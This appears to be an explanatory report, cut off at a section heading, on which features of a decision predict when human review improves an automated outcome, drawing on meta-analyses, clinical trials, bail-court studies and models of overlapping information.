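# When Human Involvement Improves Automated Outcomes: Which Features of a Decision Predict It

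## What does it mean for a person to improve an automated outcome?

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch at a missile-warning centre, correctly distrusted a computer's report of an American attack. Boeing relied on pilots to correct an automatic flight-control system on its 737 MAX airliner, but 346 people died in two crashes.

Many laws and company policies require a person to approve an automated system's output, monitor it, or be able to override it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty government policies in the United States require some form of human involvement. The usual reason is safety, since a person may catch a machine's failures, including ones its makers did not foresee. But people also miss failures, and they sometimes change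 an output that was right. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

A lawmaker or manager therefore needs to know, before anything goes wrong, which decisions a person is likely to improve. The only evidence they can use is decision features, meaning properties of a decision that someone can know before the outcome. Examples include how much time there is to act and whether anyone can undo the action. The 1983 alarm being false is not a decision feature, because nobody at the console knew it was false.

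### Forms of involvement

A person can approve an output before it takes effect, as when a bank's software drafts a loan refusal and a loan officer must sign it before it is sent. A person can also monitor the system and intervene, like a driver who watches the road while the car steers itself on the motorway. In a third arrangement, the machine handles the clear cases and a person handles the rest. An airport passport gate, for example, opens for the faces it matches with confidence and sends other travellers to an officer. Finally, a person can review outputs afterwards, like a supervisor who checks a sample of last month's automatic parking fines and cancels the bad ones.

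Specialists have labels for some kinds of human involvement, but they use them differently. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a guide for organisations, uses "human-in-the-loop" for approving each decision and "human-on-the-loop" for monitoring in real time. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as "in" the loop, including monitors and people who merely rubber-stamp, so a person can be in the loop under their definition without affecting the outcome.

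Referral has the most explicit rules. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), the machine estimates the probability that a case is positive, for instance that a payment is fraudulent. It classifies the case as positive if the probability is above an upper threshold and negative if it is below a lower one. A person decides the cases in between, at a fixed cost per review. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to a person and raises the total cost of review.

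Unlike the rest, review afterwards usually comes too late for the case in hand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer noticing that performance is drifting over many patients and retraining the system. The radiologist's correction protects the current patient, while retraining protects later ones.

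The involvement discussed so far is taking part in a system's operations, which is different from holding authority over the system. The head of a city's transport department can change the goals of an automatic traffic-light network, or shut it down, without ever approving a change from red to green. AI Forum New Zealand calls this broader role "human-in-command". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) makes a related distinction between control, which is the capacity to start, constrain or stop an action, and oversight, which is watching what others do.

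People can also be part of a process without having any authority over it. When Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, self-control (which an exhausted overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly.

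If checking every case turns out to do harm, that is a reason to stop checking every case, but not a reason to deny someone the power to switch the system off.

### The comparison that answers the question

Most tasks can be done by a machine alone, a human alone, or the two together. If doctors diagnose better with a program than without it, that is a good reason to give them the program. Deciding whether to keep doctors in a process the program could run requires a different comparison, between doctors using the program and the program alone.

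Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, compared doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone on difficult kidney cases. Ninety-seven doctors worked through written case descriptions, and an answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors without AI were right 37.2% of the time. Doctors who saw suggestions from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, were right 57.5% of the time, and GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time. The suggestions raised the doctors' accuracy by about 20 points, but the doctors did not improve the automated outcome, because their accuracy with AI was still about 20 points below that of GPT-5 alone.

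These were written descriptions with the relevant facts already gathered, which left little room for what a doctor at the bedside may see or hear that never reaches the model. The loss is also not always so clear. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, found accuracy of 75% with conventional resources, 82% with AI when the clinician gave the first opinion, 85% when the AI did, and 90% for the AI alone. The difference between the combination and the AI alone was not statistically significant.

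A person can also improve on an automated outcome when the automation does not improve the person's decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chooses between cash bail and release without a deposit. The researchers randomised which hearings came with a recommendation from a risk score based on criminal history and age. The judge went against the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases, and seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. No hearing was decided by the score alone, so the researchers calculated bounds on how it would have done. They found that it would have done worse than the judge, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would not have offended if released. Comparing only the judge's decisions with and without the score would have shown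 no difference in accuracy and missed the mistakes the judge was preventing.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the two standards human augmentation and synergy. Human augmentation means the combination outperforms the human alone, while synergy means it outperforms both the human alone and the machine alone. Synergy is the stricter test, and it is the right one for someone who can choose the human, the machine or the combination. If the machine will run anyway and the only question is whether to keep a person involved, the baseline is the machine alone.

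Much research does not measure how the AI performs alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new experiments appear. In its October 2026 release, combinations of humans and AI beat humans alone by about half a standard deviation across 1,955 measured effects. Only 171 of those effects, fewer than one in ten, came with a measurement of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether a person improved the automated outcome. In that subset, the combination fell short of the better of the human alone and the AI alone by about a third of a standard deviation. This is not quite the effect of adding a person to an AI, because the human alone was sometimes the better of the two. The experiments that measured the AI alone may also differ from the others.

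### Counting gains and losses

When a person checks a machine, two kinds of change matter. A correct override turns a wrong output into a right result. A wrong override turns a right output into a wrong result. The value of the person depends on how often each happens and what each is worth, minus the cost of having the person there:

Net benefit per case = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·W − k

Here p is the base rate of automation error, the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. The person corrects a share d of those errors, and each correction avoids a loss L. The person also wrongly changes a share f of the correct outputs, which make up 1 − p of the total, and each wrong change causes a loss W. The last term, k, is the cost of delay and labour, which applies whether or not the person changes anything.

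The approach has a long history in engineering. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value test for whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The test uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones, and the prior probability of a failure. Their test is for choosing between the human and the machine, whereas the formula above calculates how adding a person to the machine changes the outcome.

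Suppose a hypothetical reviewer corrects 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs. If the machine errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 60 errors and introduces 45, so total errors fall only from 100 to 85. If a better machine errs in 10 of 1,000 cases, the same reviewer fixes 6 errors and introduces about 50, so total errors rise from 10 to about 54. The reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, but the better machine leaves far fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. Somewhere between these two machine error rates is a break-even point, where the reviewer introduces as many errors as they fix.

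However, whether the check helps depends on how much harm the errors do, as well as how many there are. Suppose each error the person catches would have done ten times as much harm as each error the person introduces. Then the 6 corrections prevent 60 units of harm, while the introduced errors cause about 50. The check is worthwhile even with the better machine, provided the burden of labour and delay is less than the remaining 10 units.

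Real machines can be far worse than either of these. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its accusations wrong when no person had reviewed the case, and 44% wrong when someone had. These figures cover only accusations, not all of the system's outputs, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Still, when a machine is wrong that often, even a poor checker has many errors to correct.

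The formula needs f because a reviewer can make an outcome worse. The referral framework described earlier assumes a perfect reviewer, which sets d to 1 and f to 0 and reduces the formula to p·L − k. Under that assumption, k can still outweigh the benefit of review, but the reviewer can never make the outcome worse.

The kidney trial shows why f is worth including. Doctors there gave a diagnosis first and then saw the model's suggestion. In 178 responses the doctor began wrong and the model was right; the doctor switched to a correct answer in 85 and stayed wrong in the other 93. Only one initially correct answer became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The trial therefore showed little automation bias, the common worry that human checkers will accept a machine's output without enough checking. Doctors lost accuracy by keeping their own wrong answers, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025)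 classes as "incorrect self-reliance". Where the doctor's answer replaces the machine's, this amounts to a wrong override.

People also can't be relied on to fix errors they would make themselves, which limits d. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with paid online participants on questions of knowledge, factuality, long documents and deception. The model was wrong on about 31% of the test questions, but the people were right on only 8.9% of the test questions when the model was wrong. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers could therefore have corrected less than a third of the model's errors. The rules the researchers tried, which were based on each side's confidence, raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%.

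### Where the decision features enter

Each decision feature matters because it moves one or more of these terms.

| Decision feature | Terms | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Private information (relevant facts that the person has and the machine does not) | d, f | Raises d and lowers f |
| Novelty, or distribution shift (the cases differ from those the system was built or trained on) | p, d | Tends to raise p; may lower d, since the case can be new to the person too |
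| Base rate of automation error | p | Sets p directly |
| Time | d, f, k | Haste lowers d and can raise f; waiting adds to k |
| Reversibility (someone can notice and undo the effects in time, at acceptable cost) | L, W | Lowers the cost of whichever mistake someone can undo |
| Dependence on values (how to weigh competing goods, and not only facts) | p, L, W | Leaves people disagreeing about which outputs are wrong and what each mistake costs |

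The terms are not independent. A novel case can raise p and lower d, and we then need numbers to tell whether the net result is positive or negative. Referral, when it works, sends the person a batch in which p is higher than overall, so someone who would do harm by checking everything may do good by checking only that batch. Training, staffing and screen design also change d and f. These are part of the arrangement around the decision, and an organisation can improve them, but it often can't change the time available or the permanence of the action.

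Safety is only one reason to keep a person involved in a decision. Crootof and colleagues list nine, including the dignity of the people affected and the need for someone to hold liable, and note that a regulator may want a person there even if performance suffers. Goldenfein (2026) argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that lawmakers often leave the purpose vague. A negative net benefit counts directly against requiring a person if the purpose is safety, but otherwise it shows how much performance is lost in serving another purpose.

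## When do people improve on a machine in controlled comparisons?

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that a person and an AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The review covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the combination.

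Here g is Hedges' g, which puts results from different experiments on a common scale. It is the average score under one arrangement minus the average under another, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. A small correction removes a bias that affects small samples. If people with an AI average 70 on a test, the AI alone averages 75, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about −0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Because g is measured in standard deviations, converting −0.23 into a number of extra mistakes requires data from a particular experiment.

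The experiments behind that average differed widely, and much of the interest is in what separated the good results from the bad.

### Who is better alone

In the 2024 review, whether combining a human with an AI helped depended most clearly on which of the two did better alone. The combination outperformed both when the human was better alone (g = +0.46 relative to the human), but it did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54).

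From these figures we can nearly tell whether to keep a person in an automated process. When the AI is stronger than the human, it is the baseline, so −0.54 is the average effect of adding the person. When the human is stronger, a combination that beats the human also beats the AI, so adding the person helps.

One experiment in the review shows the contrast with almost everything but the task held constant. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, or identified birds in photographs. The researchers used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for both tasks.

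| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, people were barely better than a coin toss, and letting them decide made the result four points worse than the AI alone. On birds, letting the same kind of participant decide with the same AI improved the result by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's. The review did not test this hypothesis, but more than 95% of the systems in it left the final decision to the human, so the ability to choose between the two answers must have mattered.

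The relative accuracy of people and the machine can serve as a decision feature because an organisation can measure it on past cases before the next one arrives. The organisation does need to measure it, because a profession's general reputation for skill is a poor guide to how its members compare with a particular machine on a particular task.

In the 2024 review, neither explaining the AI's output to people nor showing them its confidence significantly changed how well the combination performed. Performance did differ by type of task. The effect size g was −0.27 when people chose among fixed options and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. This difference was statistically significant, although the gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Rules that require human approval mostly concern choices among fixed options, such as whether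 to grant a loan, which is the type of task with the worse results.

Most of those systems predated the spread of chatbots, but newer systems have not closed the gap. The October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. It found the shortfall mentioned earlier, g = −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than those in use today. If AI has since pulled further ahead of people on these tasks, the pattern in the earlier review suggests that the losses would now be larger.

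In the 2026 update, synergy was significantly better when the human and the AI each handled a different part of the task. The 2024 review contained only three experiments that fixed this division in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that the newer result is exploratory, since experiments with divided labour may have differed from the others in ways that also affected performance. The update also linked explanations to larger gains over the human alone, which the 2024 review had not found, so it seems wise not to rely heavily on any single association of this kind.

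In an editorial in the journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol reached a similar view from experience with medical imaging, calling for a clear separation of roles between AI systems and radiologists. But if the AI reads the simple scans alone and the radiologist reads the difficult ones alone, nobody checks the AI on the simple scans. Evidence for dividing the work therefore does not directly support a rule that a person must approve every output.

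### Correcting more than misleading

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a theorem that helps explain why human-AI combinations do well when the human is stronger and badly when the AI is stronger.

When a question has two possible answers, such as whether a knee is injured, the person and the AI each give a judgment, and someone makes the final decision. Three digits can record whether the person, the AI and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0). The pattern 101 means the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right, which is a correct override. The pattern 010 is a wrong override.

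The theorem assumes that the final decision never departs from a judgment the human and the AI share. Under that assumption, synergy occurs if and only if both of these hold:

- Pr(101) > Pr(010): the human corrects the AI more often than the human spoils a right answer from the AI.
- Pr(011) > Pr(100): the AI corrects the human more often than the AI misleads the human.

If the human and the AI agree, the final decision is the same as the AI's, so its accuracy is the same too. This also holds if they disagree and the final decision follows the AI. Accuracy can therefore differ from the AI's only when the final decision follows the human against the AI. These cases add Pr(101) to the AI's accuracy and subtract Pr(010), which proves the first inequality. The same argument with the roles reversed proves the second.

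A person improves an automated outcome when Pr(101) > Pr(010). This is the net-benefit formula from the previous section, assuming that all mistakes are equally harmful and review uses no resources.

Campagner and colleagues applied the theorem to seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. In one, radiologists classified knee MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI. The disagreements came out as follows:

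| Pattern | What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | The radiologist correctly overrode the AI | 202 |
| 010 | The radiologist wrongly overrode the AI | 238 |
| 011 | The AI corrected the radiologist | 46 |
| 100 | The AI misled the radiologist | 21 |

Across 1,548 decisions, accuracy was 76% for the radiologists alone, 80% for the AI alone and 77% for the two together. The AI helped the radiologists: when they disagreed with it and switched to its answer, they were right to do so 46 times and wrong 21 times. But when they kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct decisions compared with the AI alone. They also changed an answer they had shared with the AI 12 times, once rightly and 11 times wrongly, which brought the total loss to 46.

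The same counts show that the radiologists had little ability to tell good overrides from bad ones. They kept their own answer 91% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 84% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Because the AI was more accurate, it alone was right in 284 cases, while the radiologist alone was right in 223. Keeping their own answers at nearly the same rate in both situations was therefore bound to produce more wrong overrides than correct ones. With 202 correct overrides, the radiologists would have had to keep their wrong answers no more than about 71% of the time to avoid making the AI's results worse.

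This suggests a simpler reading of the pattern in the meta-analysis. A person who can't tell good overrides from bad ones will still help a machine that performs worse than they do, because they will be right in most disagreements, but will harm one that performs better. The more the machine outperforms the person, the better the person has to be at judging when to override it.

Synergy appeared in three of the seven clinical studies, one on spinal X-rays and two on different kinds of endoscopy (examination of the gut with a camera). The clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI alone in those three studies and less accurate in the other four. On the X-rays, the orthopaedists beat the AI by only three decisions in 288 (79% to 78%), but the combination reached 88%, so clinicians and an AI of nearly equal accuracy can gain a lot from each other if they make different mistakes.

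In each of the four failures, clinicians kept their own wrong answer over the AI's correct one several times as often as they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, so they lost accuracy by deferring too little. Campagner and colleagues' term for this kind of failure, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, fits their counts poorly. People who see the AI's answer first, or who see hundreds of outputs a day, may well behave differently. Five of the seven studies also used a simulated AI.

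We can't use the theorem to predict whether a person will help, because sorting decisions into these patterns requires knowing the right answers. But it does narrow the search for useful decision features to those that make people more likely to override the machine when it is wrong than when it is right. The obvious candidate is information the machine doesn't have.

### What bail judges know

Perhaps the most common argument for keeping a person involved is that they have private information the machine lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested how useful this information is in the bail courts of a large mid-Atlantic US city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

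A bail judge there decides whether to release a defendant before trial. By law, the judge's only concern should be misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or is arrested for a new crime. The judge receives a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which an algorithm calculates from facts such as age and criminal record. The report also contains facts the algorithm doesn't use, including a description of the charges and a court officer's notes on issues like mental illness. Judges overrode the algorithm in about 18% of cases.

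Those overrides are hard to evaluate for two reasons. A lenient judge releases more people than a strict one, and will probably see more misconduct for that reason alone. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the results of following the algorithm are only partly known.

Angelova and colleagues accounted for leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they compared the resulting misconduct with the misconduct that would follow from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because of a general preference for leniency will then match it exactly. Any difference comes from how the judge and the algorithm rank defendants by risk.

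To estimate the outcomes they couldn't observe, the researchers used the way the court assigned cases. About 60 judges rotated through shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. The judges therefore saw similar groups of defendants but released different shares of them. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The line's value at that point estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the score were released, as the algorithm alone would do with its cut-off at that score. They repeated this for cut-offs covering the range of the judges' release rates.

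Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges and found that overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, a figure they kept in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. About 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is much less precise.

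The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. So the results probably can't be explained by the judges having a different goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. The algorithm was a simple points system, and a more complex machine-learning model would have beaten an estimated 95% of the judges.

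The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm and treated defendants of different races more equally. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were likely to be worse than the algorithm with the rest. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts it used. The researchers then modeled each group's decisions from those facts alone, and the two models performed almost identically. But the better judges outperformed their model, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The difference therefore seems to come from facts the algorithm did not use.

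Both groups had access to such facts. The worse judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither was a strong sign of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from the court officer, which predicted misconduct. They also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a hearing where someone else on pretrial release faced a new charge for a serious violent crime, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next few shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

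So private information helps less reliably than its reputation suggests. It can lead to more correct overrides but also more wrong ones, because a person who knows more facts has more irrelevant facts to act on. Although private information gave these judges a chance to improve on the machine, most of them did not.

Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which judges were better, though former police officers were less likely to be among them. Past performance was a better predictor. If one judge's misconduct rate relative to the algorithm was one point worse than another's in the first half of their cases, it tended to be about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

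The 90% figure may not apply everywhere, for two reasons. These judges generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. A judge who questioned the defendant at length might learn more. Also, much of what the better judges used was already in writing, and adding it to the algorithm would weaken the case for the judge.

### Why another trial favoured the judge

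The randomised bail trial in Dane County, described earlier, seems to point the other way. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge made clearly fewer unnecessary demands for cash bail (false positives) than the risk score would have made alone. But they found no significant difference in false negatives, where a person released without cash bail commits a new crime.

How much this favours the judge depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. The judge did clearly better than the score when an unnecessary demand for cash bail counted at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a crime. At lower weights the comparison was inconclusive, and the score was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried. They used interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and present the results as an illustration of their method.

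The results from the two cities probably differ largely because the teams asked different questions. Suppose 100 people come before a court, and 25 of them would commit a crime if released without cash bail. An algorithm ranks all 100 perfectly by risk, but its designers set the cut-off too low, so it recommends cash bail for the riskiest 40, 15 more than necessary. Ben-Michael and colleagues would count those 15 as errors because they evaluate the algorithm's recommendations as they stand. Angelova and colleagues would first move the cut-off to match the judge's own rate. If the judge required cash bail from 25 people, the algorithm would then recommend it for only the riskiest 25 and make no errors.

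Each comparison is right for a different decision. If a court is about to let the tool decide alone at its existing cut-off, the tool's harshness is a real harm, and the judge prevents some of it. If the court can adjust the tool, it may be able to remove much of the harshness without a judge. The remaining question is whether the judge predicts who is dangerous better than the score does, which the Dane County results don't settle.

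The studies also involved different scores, courts and judges, and cash bail differs from detention because some people pay it. The Dane County judge might also have resembled the better 10% in the other city. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the two results as a contradiction that more data will resolve in favour of one side.

### How much the two sides know in common

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) varied private information directly in an experiment with professional radiologists. The experiment changed whether they saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that was not available to the AI. The contextual information improved diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not do so uniformly, even though AI had matched human experts on various prediction tasks. The latest version, revised in November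 2025, starts from the point that full automation may not be the best choice when people have information the AI lacks.

A good prediction can fail to help an expert. One explanation is that people count the same evidence twice. For example, a radiologist who sees a shadow on an X-ray and suspects pneumonia may become more confident when an AI also reports pneumonia. But if the AI based its report on the same shadow, the report added little, and the extra confidence is unjustified.

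Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. The world contains many small, equally informative clues about some unknown quantity. The human sees some of the clues and the AI sees others, with some overlap. The overlap coefficient is

λ = (clues that both the AI and the human have) / (all the clues the AI has)

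When λ is 0, all of the AI's information is new to the human, and when λ is 1, the human already has all of it. In the model, the human knows how reliable each source is but treats the two as independent, and so double-counts the information they share.

Let τ_H and τ_A measure how much the human and the AI each know, and let τ_0 measure how much anyone would know before seeing a clue. Writing T for the sum τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A, the expected squared error of each arrangement is:

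- Human alone: 1 / (τ_0 + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ_0 + τ_A)
- Combined: 1 / T + 2λτ_A / T²

The term 1 / T is the error that would remain if the two sources were independent. The next term is the penalty for overlap, which is zero when λ is 0.

When τ_0 and τ_H are both 1, the best arrangement depends on λ and on how much the AI knows relative to the human. With λ at one quarter, the combination is best until the AI knows about 2.6 times as much as the human, and beyond that the AI is better alone. With λ at two thirds, a weak AI makes the human worse, so the human should work alone until the AI knows about 0.67 times as much. The combination is best from there up to about 1.1 times, after which the AI should work alone. Once λ passes three quarters, the combination is not best at any level of AI ability.

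When λ is two thirds, the AI starts to do better alone while it still lacks about a quarter of the human's clues. Removing the human loses those clues but still improves the result, because the human's double-counting does more harm than the extra clues do good. Having relevant, true information that the machine lacks is therefore not enough to make a person useful.

In this model, a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always improve on the AI if they had any evidence of their own. Amin and colleagues conclude that training, or screens that separate what is new in the AI's output from what the person already knows, could keep people useful for longer. They also show how valuable independent evidence can be. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A positive result from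 either implies a 6.5% chance of disease. If both give a positive result based on independent evidence, the chance is 83%.

The model is theoretical, and Amin and colleagues list measuring λ in real occupations as future work. Byun and Wilder (2026) offer some related evidence in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They compared predictions by people and by large language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that the errors were positively correlated, so when people's predictions were too high, the models' predictions tended to be too high as well. Telling a model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. If people and models tend to err in the same direction, a person will often agree with the outputs that most need correcting.

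When deciding where to keep people, it is useful to ask whether the person has relevant facts that nobody can readily give the machine, and whether people in that position have shown that they use such facts well. The answer to the first question is clearly yes for a nurse who can see that a patient has turned grey since the last blood test, and probably no for an official who reads the same file as the software.

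### What averages leave out

Almost all of this evidence concerns average performance on ordinary cases, but many rules requiring a person exist because of rare disasters, which an experiment can easily miss. If a machine makes a catastrophic error once in 100,000 decisions, a study with 1,891 cases, like the Dane County data, has less than a 2% chance of including one. The other bail study, with 37,855 cases, would have about a 31% chance.

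Even when a rare disaster does occur in an experiment, a measure of accuracy counts it as only one mistake. Suppose a reviewer adds 2,000 more ordinary errors than they remove over 100,000 decisions, and each of these errors does one unit of harm. Accuracy would fall by two percentage points, which would favor using the machine alone. But if the decisions also include one catastrophic error that would do a million units of harm, the reviewer is worth having as long as they have more than a 0.2% chance of stopping it.

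We can't tell from the experiments how likely a reviewer is to prevent a disaster, because skill on ordinary cases may not carry over to emergencies. People might do best in what the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken leg" cases, in which an unusual fact makes a normally good prediction worthless, but they might also be most confused in an emergency. A reviewer can also cause a disaster by overriding a machine that was right, and that risk is just as hard to measure from a few thousand routine decisions.

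## Do people help more when the situation is new?

People tend to catch up with a machine, and occasionally outperform it, when a case is unlike those the machine learned from. This is mostly because the machine performs worse on such cases. Whether adding a person then improves the outcome depends on whether the case is also new to the person and whether anyone notices that it is new.

### What counts as new

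A case is new to a machine if neither its training examples nor its programmed rules show how to decide it, and new to a person if neither their training nor their experience does.

A case can be new to the machine, the person, or both. A delivery robot trained in Arizona may encounter snow for the first time while its remote supervisor, who grew up in Minnesota, is used to it. A doctor may never have seen an unusual tumour that appears in several hundred of the million skin photographs used to train the program assisting them. In the first weeks of an epidemic of an unknown virus, the cases are new to both the hospital's software and its doctors.

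Novelty is different from rarity. A condition that affects one patient in 10,000 is rare, but a database of ten million patients contains about a thousand examples of it. A novel case can also be common. Once the unknown virus has spread, half the patients on a ward may have it, while software built before the outbreak had no examples of it to learn from.

Novelty is also different from private information. A bank clerk who knows that a customer is on holiday in Spain has a fact that the fraud software lacks, but a customer going on holiday is not a new situation. Conversely, a person and a machine can look at the same strange image without either having extra facts about it.

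### Why a machine can be confident when it is wrong

The frequency of each kind of input x, P(x), can change between a machine's training and its use. So can P(y | x), the probability that y is the right answer for a given input. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the images look different but the same shadow still indicates the same disease, so only P(x) has changed. If fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, P(y | x) changes, because a payment that used to be safe is now suspect even though it looks the same.

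Software can detect a change in the inputs by comparing them with the training data. One method is to train a second program to tell old inputs from new ones. If the program does better than guessing, the inputs have changed. For a single case, software can measure the distance to the most similar training examples. Neither method detects a change in P(y | x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, when the inputs look the same. That change can be detected only once the outcomes are known, which for a loan may take years.

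A detected shift may also be harmless. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, looked for shifts that would hurt the accuracy of a program for predicting whether defendants would break the terms of their release. Training the program on one gender and testing it on the other changed its accuracy by about one percentage point. Training it only on defendants aged 25 or over lowered its accuracy on younger ones by about 13 points. The patterns it had learned carried over to the new gender but not to the younger defendants.

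A classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether a case is new. Many classifiers add up weighted inputs to get a score s, then convert it into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose every training case had a score between −2 and 2. The classifier's confidence on those cases would never exceed about 88%. If a faulty sensor then sends an implausibly large reading and the score comes to 10, the formula gives a probability of 99.995%. Its confidence is higher for this case than for any it was trained on, because the formula doesn't measure how far a case is from the training data.

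Under the kind of referral described earlier, in which a person decides only the cases with a middling probability, the faulty reading would never reach a person. An organisation that wants people to take unfamiliar cases needs a separate check for unfamiliarity.

### The broken leg

The usual argument for giving unfamiliar cases to people has two premises:

1. Machines make more mistakes on cases unlike their training data.
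2. People can reason about such cases from general knowledge of how the world works.

The conclusion is that people should decide the unfamiliar cases. The first premise is often true, though the gender split shows that it has exceptions. But even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the person is also more accurate than the machine on these cases. If the machine's accuracy falls from 95% to 80% on unfamiliar cases and the person's falls only from 75% to 73%, the person's accuracy suffers less, but the machine is still the better choice.

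All three premises hold in Meehl's 1954 broken-leg example. A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. The person's advantage is partly private information, but adding the injury to the formula would not be enough to fix the prediction. Without past cases of professors with broken legs, the formula would have no basis for weighting the injury. A person doesn't need such cases because they know how a broken leg affects someone's plans for the evening.

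The example is persuasive because the fact is easy to verify and its effect is nearly certain. Most apparent exceptions are less clear. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones. If 1% of cases are real exceptions and a clinician overrides the formula in 10% of cases, at least 90% of the overrides are unjustified.

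Meehl had grounds for this worry. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes Meehl's review of about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical ones. The clinicians had all the facts the formulas used and more, so they could have noticed broken legs. The formulas were still more accurate in almost every study.

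### Workers who caught a faulty score

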